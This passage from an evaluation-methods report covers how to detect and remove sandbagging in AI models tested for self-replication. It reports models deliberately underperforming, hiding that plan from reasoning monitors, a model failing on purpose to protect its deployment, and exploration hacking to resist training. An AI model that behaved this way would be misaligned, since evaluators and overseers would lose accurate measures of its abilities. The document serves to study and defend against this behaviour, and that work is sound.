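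Some of the evidence also applies to replication tests. Deliberate underperformance doesn't seem to depend on the subject, and a model that can pick wrong answers to chemistry questions can presumably also enter a wrong command. The mathematics experiment and Apollo's labelling runs both suggest that information about consequences can change what a model does. A model that notices an artificial coding task is also likely to notice a request to copy its own weights.

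The rates from these experiments don't carry over to replication tests. In the mathematics experiment, the model learned about the consequences and the 50% limit from its instructions. A typical replication prompt mentions neither, so the model would have to draw on its training for both, and these experiments don't show how often it would.

The question tests also make sandbagging easier to prove. An MMLU question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing. If a model scores 5%, it must know many of the answers it is avoiding. In a replication test, a model scores zero whether it is unable to replicate or fails on purpose. The experimenters also knew each model's normal score before they gave it a reason to do badly. An evaluator running a replication test on a new model usually has no earlier score for comparison.

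Results from agents doing longer tasks are more relevant but need the same care. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its services during coding work, a sensitive monitor that could see everything the model wrote and did caught it nearly every time. That is encouraging for detecting sabotage, but a model could deliberately fail a replication test without taking any harmful action that a monitor could see.

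A developer could test this directly without much difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 would suit the test because it produced a working replica in 81% of the Palisade runs that it didn't refuse. In one group of runs, a document on the server would state that any model that replicates will be retrained to remove the ability. In a second group, the document would attach a trivial consequence to success, and a third group would have no document. With 40 unrefused runs in each group, a fall from about 32 successes to 20 in the first group alone would be hard to attribute to chance or to the distraction of an extra file. Equal success in all three groups would suggest that the model doesn't hide the ability to avoid retraining, though a model that recognised the document as bait could produce the same result.

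## Testing a model for sandbagging

The experiment suggested for Claude Opus 4.6 would show whether the model responds to one incentive, the threat of retraining. But a model might underperform for a reason nobody has thought of, or because someone trained it to, so evaluators also need methods that don't depend on guessing the motive. The main ones differ a lot in the access they require:

| Method | What the evaluator looks for | Access needed |
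|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and reasoning | Deliberate mistakes, or a written plan to fail | Logs, ideally with the full reasoning |
| Comparing scores | A score too low for the model's size or its other results | Scores from other models and related tasks |
| Below-chance tests | A score worse than guessing | Multiple-choice questions |
| Noise injection | A score that rises when the evaluator damages the model | Permission to alter the weights |
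| Probes | Internal signs of dishonesty | The numbers the model computes internally |

### How far to trust the model's reasoning

An agent's actions rarely show whether it failed on purpose, as OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Evaluators therefore look for a plan to fail in the agent's written reasoning.

That evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning gives monitors less to work with than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The system card has the figures for sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous scientific knowledge, and both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the reasoning behind every question that a model got right normally and wrong under the instruction. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught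 nearly all of Sol's cases and fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of coding tasks it caught none of Astra's. (Sol didn't underperform on those even when told to.)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the monitor finds nothing. If the monitor catches 99% of cases and never flags an honest model, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it catches only 11%, the chance falls to about 9%. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence that a model like Sol is not sandbagging, but very weak evidence that Astra is not, if Astra is trying to hide it. An explicit plan to fail in either model's reasoning is strong evidence of sandbagging.

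Astra hid its sandbagging on WMDP only when OpenAI told it to. Mentioning that someone was monitoring its reasoning made no clear difference on that benchmark. This is mildly reassuring, but a model with its own reasons to sandbag would presumably also have reasons to hide it.

The choice of monitor also matters. The first layer of OpenAI's general misalignment monitor had access to the models' actions and reasoning, yet it flagged almost none of the WMDP cases for either model, even when neither was trying to hide. A developer that runs a general safety monitor over its replication tests shouldn't assume that the monitor would detect sandbagging.

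Neither model could secretly solve difficult maths problems during coding work without a monitor noticing, but deciding to fail takes much less thought. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI published alongside its own, found that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' human work half the time without writing any reasoning. For Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes. (Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.)

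Outside evaluators are in a worse position because they often get only summaries of the model's reasoning. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. Replication runs are long too, so an outside evaluator should ask for the full reasoning before treating the lack of a confession as evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging.

The trend may continue. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the design until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture isn't why Astra controls its reasoning so well, but is still looking for the cause.

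### Comparing scores

Evaluators can compare scores without special access to the model. A model is worth investigating if it does no better than a much smaller one or does far worse at replication than at ordinary server work.

But honest models have odd scores too. In one of Taylor and colleagues' tests, models played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The small model Llama-3.1-8B avoided losing in 97% of games, which was surprisingly high compared with much larger models such as Mistral Large. An evaluator who expected larger models to do better would have suspected an honest model of holding back. Comparisons between tasks have a different limitation, since they can only reveal a model that underperforms on some tasks and not others.

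### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists sometimes use a symptom validity test to judge whether a patient is faking memory loss. The test asks a series of questions with two possible answers each, so someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 50 questions, a guesser would get 17 or fewer right less than 2% of the time, so a patient who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Few fakers score that low, so a higher score doesn't rule out faking.

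*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. No model scored below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, but by favouring the middle of the list: it picked option E 32% of the time and F 26%. When the right answer to a physics question was E, Llama scored 33 percentage points higher than under normal instructions.

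The position of the answers in the original questions could have caused this, so Cacioli rotated the options in a second trial, described in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E 51% of the time in the original order and 50% after the rotation, even though E then held a different answer. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. Individual answers were less stable, with Llama keeping the same letter on only 37% of questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. The overall pattern is still hard to explain unless Llama was following position.

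Scores did fall below chance when Cacioli instead told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct. Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. The models could evidently avoid right answers, but telling them to "underperform" didn't make them do it.

Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for the shift in position instead. Checking for it takes almost no effort, but he saw it clearly in only one model, doesn't know how often an honest model under pressure would show it, and expects that more sophisticated models could underperform without it. Below-chance tests look no better for large models, since Astra and Sol scored 68.9% on WMDP while sandbagging, far above the 25% or so they would have got by guessing.

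The clinical test doesn't work for replication because the chance of succeeding by guessing is essentially zero, and no score can fall below that. An evaluator could instead write multiple-choice questions about the steps, such as which of ten commands would start a model server. A score well under 10% would be suspicious, but a score at or above 10% would show very little. An agent can also know the right command and still be unable to finish a run.

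### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposes slightly damaging a model at random and checking whether it improves. The damage should make a model worse if it isn't sandbagging, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

They add small random numbers to the weights, run the test, and repeat with larger and larger numbers, in 100 steps. They do all of this five times with fresh random numbers, which makes 500 damaged versions. If *b* is the undamaged model's score and *m* is the best score that any damaged version gets, the improvement ratio is

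*φ* = *m* / *b*.

An honest model's ratio is usually slightly above 1, because the best of so many attempts benefits from luck. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Training | 1.00 | 5.00 |
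| Mistral Large, school maths | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral case is the most relevant because nobody told the model to do badly. While looking through files, it read a note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at maths. It then got about 20 of 30 questions right, and it mentioned the risk to its deployment in its reasoning. Two of the damaged versions got all 30 right and didn't mention the note. If a damaged version had a two-in-three chance on each question, it would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for these scores.

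The largest ratio is less impressive than it looks. No score can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium began below 10%. That is far worse than guessing on questions that mostly have four options, and a below-chance test would probably have caught it too. (The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, which may be why it behaved unlike Cacioli's models.)

The evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't have to see them, so a developer could offer this test to outsiders without handing over the model. Tice and colleagues built the test into Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

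Replication would be much harder to test this way. An agent that never succeeds has a baseline of zero, so the ratio is undefined. A single working copy from a damaged version would still prove the ability, but trying 500 versions once each in eight-hour runs would take 4,000 hours of running time. A long task also gives the damage more chances to cause a failure. If it made the agent fail one step in a hundred, and the agent couldn't recover from a failed step, only 37% of 100-step runs would finish. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on more demanding work and name software engineering as a next test. An evaluator therefore learns almost nothing if no damaged version replicates.

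### Probing the activations

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The evaluator trains it on examples labelled honest or dishonest, then applies it to new text. Probes don't depend on written reasoning, so they could become more important as models write less of it. Outsiders can use probes only on open models or with the developer's help.

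In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth, and nobody could have told which from the words alone. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

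That is a strong result, but Hollinsworth and colleagues aimed to detect false statements, and an agent can fail a replication test without making any. To get around this for sabotage, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supply the answer "No" for the probe to score. After a failed replication run, an evaluator could ask in the same way whether the agent had done its best.

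Evaluators should test a probe on a known sandbagger before relying on it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another. Even with a 94% detection rate and a 3% false-positive rate, if one model in a hundred sandbags, a model that the probe flags on a single answer has only about a 24% chance of being a sandbagger.

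### The auditing game

Each of these methods looks better when the researcher already knows which model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, had people who didn't know try several of them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size tried to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

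The red team's two sandbaggers were model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can check their methods against a known truth. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B and were password-locked, meaning that each underperformed unless a particular string appeared in the prompt. With the password, the red team could prove that the ability was there. The three honest models were derived from other models. The red team gave harmless quirks to some of the five models so that odd behaviour alone wouldn't identify a sandbagger.

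In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. A sandbagger counted as caught if the estimate was 90% or more, and an honest model counted as cleared if the estimate was 50% or less.

| Model | Really sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
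|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five right in phase one and two in phase two. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. (The scoring rules encouraged extreme answers, so the high figures probably overstate how sure the team was.)

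The blue team did very badly in phase one. It wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model it would deploy. Its one correct answer, Oak, was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. Changing the prompt raised Cedar's scores less than it raised the scores of some honest models. The probes flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms elsewhere, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

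Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had an ordinary copy of the same model as a trusted reference, but still found Yew suspicious, for instance when it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew looked like a larger model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Honest agents also repeat failed commands in replication tests, and an evaluator who expects a model to be capable could mistake this for sandbagging.

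The blue team had done better in an easier practice game. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and cleared all three honest models. Reading transcripts may therefore catch crude sandbagging, which is probably closer to what today's models would do without special training.

### What one demonstration did

In phase two, the blue team trained four of the five models on a single correct solution by a stronger Claude model and checked whether their scores on that test rose. Cedar's scores jumped across several tests, and the team correctly changed its mind. It ran out of time to train Yew or to try this on the hacking tasks. Instead, it trained Oak on solutions to two other tests, saw no improvement at hacking, and wrongly cleared it of sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one hacking solution,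 its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

One demonstration was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' performance. It was a less reliable way to identify them, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on some reasoning tasks. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, much less than the training did.

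Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate for now on removing sandbagging, which may be easier than detecting it. This suits a replication test because, if training raises the score above the threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards whether the model was sandbagging or the first set-up was poor. Detection still matters, since a developer would want to know whether its model had tried to deceive it.

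Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise their scores, so a helpful-only version that fails a replication test could still be sandbagging. Training on a different task helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but hardly helped Oak. Likewise, a model that hides only its replication ability might improve after training on a demonstration of replication but not after training on ordinary server work.

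After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise to the models' weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where they weren't. A difference that small would have been hard to use to detect sandbagging, and the 1.09 ratio is far below those that Tice and colleagues found for their own password-locked models. Training can evidently cause underperformance that adding noise doesn't remove.

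### How much carries over to replication

Most of the game's tests were questions or short tasks with clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work. Replication falls in between, because an evaluator can easily check whether a copy works, but an agent can fail in many ways before producing one. The study also covered only ten models, counting the practice game, and one blue team, so its results don't provide detection rates.

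The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, which could bias the results in either direction. The models didn't have to decide when to fail, so their reasoning contained no plan to detect. A model that had to work out when to fail might be easier to catch. However, it might be harder to fix, because it could recognise the training and perform well only while the training lasted. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to restore than real sandbaggers for a similar reason. The success with one demonstration is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee the same result with a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals.

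Training an agent on a demonstration of replication could also let it pass the test by copying. Most models in the tic-tac-toe game became nearly perfect after a single example, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the winning sequence. Similarly, an agent trained on one successful replication could repeat the commands if the test used the same machines and passwords. The evaluator should change the addresses, the software and the order of the obstacles before retesting the agent, so that it has to solve the task to pass.

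## Training the model to bring out hidden ability

In the auditing game, training on one correct solution worked where new prompts had mostly failed. Training changes the model itself, while a model that only gets a new prompt can fail again if it has a habit of failing or a reason to fail. Training can also fix ordinary under-elicitation. In METR's 2024 measurements, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its score much more than METR's work on the scaffold did.

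### Learning from examples and from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on correct examples, called demonstrations. For replication, a demonstration could be the log of a run in which an agent installed a model on a new machine and started it. At each point in the log, the training program computes the probability the model gave the next word, then adjusts the weights to raise it. The model has no control over what the log contains. If it would have typed a command that fails, the adjustment makes that command less likely, whether the model would have typed it by mistake or on purpose.

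Shlegeris and Stastny of Redwood Research write that when the training and test tasks are similar, training on demonstrations should make a model perform as well as the demonstrations, or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is lower. So if a model still can't start a copy after training on good demonstrations, it probably couldn't before. One important exception they mention is that an AI may do better with its own approach than by imitating a person's.

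In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This doesn't require demonstrations, and it seems to suit replication because a program can check whether the new copy responds. But training can only reinforce success if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Password-locked models

In 2024 researchers knew of few natural cases of hidden ability, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created some in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password.

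A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding, maths and finding mistakes in code, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, possibly because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

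The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, left performance on many tasks well below the level reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score less convincing as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

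They also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds, each time producing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes. It did worse on maths because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at maths, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods: examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

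These results may overstate how well training works against real sandbagging. A password lock is a simple rule that researchers added at the end of training, so it may be easier to remove than a habit the model developed earlier. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to be locked from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

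### When the teacher is weaker than the model

An evaluator may have only weaker models to learn from. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, which it did in up to 90% of cases. The people trying to restore its performance had ten verified answers and two weaker models as teachers. The Decoder's article on the study gives the results:

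| Training method | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on maths |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed |
| Fine-tuning on weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone usually failed because the model learned to give convincing wrong answers that its weaker teacher accepted. That should be less of a problem for replication, since a working copy is easier to check than a proof. But reinforcement learning on the ten verified problems also failed, because the model didn't try the right answers until it was fine-tuned. Training for replication could fail the same way.

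Training recovered much less of the hidden ability when the model could tell training from deployment. With the weaker teacher, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. The model could answer correctly during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can replicate can partly get around this by recording successes during training as well as in the final test. A model that replicates on an unfamiliar machine during training has shown that it can, even if it later fails.

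*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* gives another reason for caution. Its experiments restored performance by making models worse at following their system prompts, which contained the instruction to sandbag. Part of Ryd and colleagues' success may have the same explanation. This effect would not restore performance in a model that sandbags without being instructed to.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

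Developers also train models to estimate what an attacker could do with them. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to remove the model's refusals and then trained it on tasks in each field.

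The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the trained model no longer refused to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the trained version beat the human experts. The trained model still scored slightly below o3, an older OpenAI model, on most of OpenAI's own biology tests.

Training barely changed the cybersecurity scores. A small improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. Fine-tuning on successful runs and choosing among several possible actions added no more than four percentage points.

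The cyber result is more relevant to replication, because cyber challenges and replication both involve long sequences of commands on unfamiliar machines. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as misjudging time, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. METR's procedure counts giving up early as a spurious failure, on the assumption that it is easy to fix. But the model still gave up early after Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 cyber challenges. Evaluators should therefore check that a failure is easy to fix before they discount it.

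The training might also have been inadequate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was fairly limited and their scaffolds were simple, and a determined attacker could improve on both. They did not train the model to replicate. They also left out AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from OpenAI's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to help much.

### Exploration hacking

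A model can resist reinforcement learning by never trying the actions that the evaluator wants to reinforce. This is exploration hacking. In the method that Jang and colleagues used, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The effect of attempt *i* on the update depends on

*r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, every difference is zero and the update carries no signal.

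If the evaluator uses groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds 20% of the time will produce a success in about 83% of groups. A model that holds back so reliably that it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts will produce one in fewer than 1% of groups, so most of the training will do nothing. Training also does nothing when an honest model can't do the task, so a flat training curve is weak evidence of inability.

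Jang and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter models to resist in this way. On an AI research task, a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while one trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500. On biosecurity questions, another model improved in ordinary contexts but got worse in what looked like a dangerous-capability test, although training rewarded correct answers in both.

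Supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the models' performance, because it trained them on right answers they had avoided trying. Ten steps were enough on the biosecurity questions. A coding model recovered in about 100 steps using successful examples from a model less than a third of its size. Monitors also detected the sandbagging models, even from their final outputs alone. Adding moderate noise to the weights raised the models' scores, although stronger noise destroyed the ability. These results are encouraging, but the models reasoned openly about underperforming, and a more careful sandbagger might not.

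Resisting training was harder on tasks with finer-grained scores. An evaluator could therefore reward an agent for each replication milestone it reaches, so that failed attempts earn different scores. A model could still defeat this by always stopping at the same milestone. Clymer of Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it tries it. That should work reasonably well for replication, since the evaluator knows how to set up inference and can name the next step.

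Jang and colleagues conclude that today's models don't hack exploration spontaneously. The behaviour was rare when models learned from the system prompt only that they were in training. But 12 frontier models also took a biology test in which they could find files about their training. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained full information, including how accuracy affected deployment, and 17.9% when they contained the least.

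The 17.9% figure is hard to reconcile with a simple "no". But if the behaviour is random, that rate is far too low to stop reinforcement learning. A model that held back in 17.9% of attempts and succeeded in the rest would have about a one-in-a-million chance of holding back in all eight attempts of a group. However, the figure is an average, and some models had higher rates. The experiment also didn't train the models, so it doesn't show whether they would have continued to hold back during training.

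### Training a model to replicate

None of these studies trained a model on replication, and doing so would take a lot of money or time. METR estimates that setting up durable inference takes an expert more than 20 hours. If one demonstration takes that long, it would cost over $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and a hundred would cost over $200,000. Reinforcement learning doesn't need expert demonstrations, but it does need many attempts by the model. Greenblatt and colleagues generated 32,000 answers over 50 rounds. The same number of three-hour replication runs would take 96,000 hours, or about 11 years if run one at a time.

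Demonstrations have become easier to get now that some agents can replicate. An evaluator could train another model on logs like those from Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs in the Palisade study. Such logs would be less useful for testing a model that might have found a better method than any existing agent uses.

The logs would also be hazardous, because anyone who stole them could train another model to replicate. The model the evaluator trained would also be better at escaping than the original. The evaluator would therefore have to train it on an isolated network and restrict access to the results. Wallace and colleagues kept their worst-case models private and published only a general description of the method.

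A cheaper and safer approach is to train on harmless versions of single steps, such as moving an unrelated open model to a second server. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest first giving the model demonstrations of subtasks that a trusted model does well and examples of how to divide up a long task, then using reinforcement learning on the rest. However, a model that hides only its ability to replicate may improve on the single steps and still fail the full run.

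Outside evaluators often can't do any of this training because they don't have the weights of closed models. Even with the weights, few could match the budget and training system that Wallace and colleagues had. The developer could run the training for them while they chose the final test and read the logs, but they would then have to trust that the developer had trained the model properly.

### Teaching or revealing

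Suppose training raises a model's replication rate from 0% to 60%. The model may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. Which is true hardly matters if the claim is about theft, since a thief with enough money could do the same training. It does matter if the claim is about a model acting alone, because a model that needed hundreds of expert demonstrations to learn replication probably couldn't have replicated by itself beforehand.

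The number of examples is a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why with toy models. If a model already knows 1,024 ways to respond and one example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty. It tells the model which ability to use. Teaching takes longer because the examples have to cover everything the model doesn't know. If a task requires *n* separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, the expected number of examples needed to see them all is

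*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

For 30 pieces, that is about 120 examples.

But one log of a replication run may contain every command the agent needs, so counting logs can mislead. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information about the task the model absorbs. During the first pass through *n* examples, the evaluator adds up the model's prediction error on each one just before training on it. If that total is *M* bits and the finished model's average error on new examples is *L* bits, the information absorbed is

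*M* − *nL*.

Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and its error ends at 0.2 bits per example. If the error starts at 3 bits and drops to 0.2 after one example, the total is 22.8 bits, of which the model has absorbed only 2.8. If the error falls steadily over all 100 examples, the total is about 160 bits, of which the model has absorbed about 140. The first pattern suggests that training revealed an ability the model already had, and the second that training taught it. An early drop can also mean that the model has only learned the format of the answers, so the evaluator should score only the parts that require the skill. The result also depends on the training method, which has to stay the same across comparisons.

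Evaluators can also consider how little of the model they have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model, which has had only its initial training on general text, and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is very little room for a new skill in server administration, so a similar gain there would strongly suggest that the model already had the ability.

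The evaluator can also give the same training to a model that lacks the skill and test both on machines that didn't appear in the demonstrations. Here are some invented results:

| Demonstrations | Tested model | Model that lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 5% |
| 64 | 60% | 20% |
| 512 | 60% | 55% |

The tested model improved sharply after one demonstration, which suggests that training revealed an ability it already had. The other model improved slowly and seems to have been learning the ability. If both had improved sharply after one demonstration, the log might have supplied the answer, or the test might have been too easy.

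The comparison model could also be hiding the skill, so it is hard to be sure that the model lacks it. A small, older model is a fairly safe choice, but it may learn everything more slowly. To check for this, the evaluator could train both models to use an invented cloud service with commands new to both. If the tested model needs 200 examples to learn the invented service but only one to start replicating, fast learning is a poor explanation for the jump.

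Clymer points out that training on tasks close to the final test may teach the model the answers, while training on very different tasks could let it sandbag only on the test. An evaluator could try both. If only training on the similar tasks raises the score, it is still unclear whether the training taught the model the answers or revealed an ability it already had. A developer who wants to claim that the model can't replicate by itself should assume that the training revealed the ability.

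## Calculating what a negative result still allows

A model may still fail to replicate after its evaluators have improved the scaffold, lengthened the runs and trained it on demonstrations. The evaluators can then calculate how high its success rate might be if it was only unlucky, and how likely it is that the whole test missed an ability the model has.

### How much could be luck

If the runs are independent and the model succeeds with probability *p* in each, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5%:

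*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every run. The bound falls slowly:

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 39% |
| 85 | 3.5% | 30% |

Twenty consecutive failures don't rule out a model that would probably make a working copy if given ten tries. The last row of the table is GPT-5.1's record in the Palisade study. The bound is the highest success rate that the runs can't exclude, and a model's real rate may be lower.

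Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a developer can publish this bound without running more tests, since it already has the data. Readers can also estimate the bound themselves by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives nearly the same answer when there are 30 or more.

The claim about Model X was that it succeeds in at most one attempt in twenty. To support this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 59 runs without a success. Each run can take up to seven days, so doing them one after another could take more than a year, and most would have to run in parallel. If one run succeeds, the evaluator needs 93 runs in total, with no other successes.

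METR's rule is to repeat the tasks until the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold. The rule includes a correction for stopping early, because an evaluator who keeps checking has several chances to clear a model by luck. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a model succeeds exactly 5% of the time. An evaluator who clears models after 59 runs with no successes, or after 93 with one, would wrongly clear this model about 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A simple correction is to allow a 2.5% error at each check, which raises the required runs to 72 and 110.

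METR doesn't think it's very important to go from 95% to 99% confidence, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. But it says evaluators may need much more than 95% for abilities with a high chance of causing a catastrophe. In the Model X example, reaching 99% confidence would take 90 runs without a success.

### Runs that fail together

These bounds are too low if the runs aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Repeating one of those tasks would have revealed almost nothing about the others. Likewise, sixty failures on one server configuration are good evidence about that configuration but much weaker evidence about other configurations.

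Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If the runs come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Sixty runs split evenly across six configurations, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 32, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 9%. (The correction is rough. A fuller statistical model that Kaur recommends gives about 7%.) If every run on a configuration ends the same way, the sixty are worth only six, and the bound is 39%. An evaluator who can afford sixty runs should therefore spread them over as many configurations as possible.

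Kaur also warns against counting retries as separate trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. The same applies to an agent that tries a hundred times to start a server within one replication run.

### Failures at single steps

Calculating a bound from component tests is harder because it depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In the 2024 Google DeepMind study of Gemini 1.0, one task had four milestones. Researchers started the agent from a prepared state ten times at each milestone, and it failed every time. They concluded that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below one in 2,700.

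Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts an agent with that record could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The record allows a success rate of up to about 8.8% at each milestone, if the rate is the same at all four. At that rate, an agent that loses all its progress when it fails has a 0.006% chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs from any given start. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and has about a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts.

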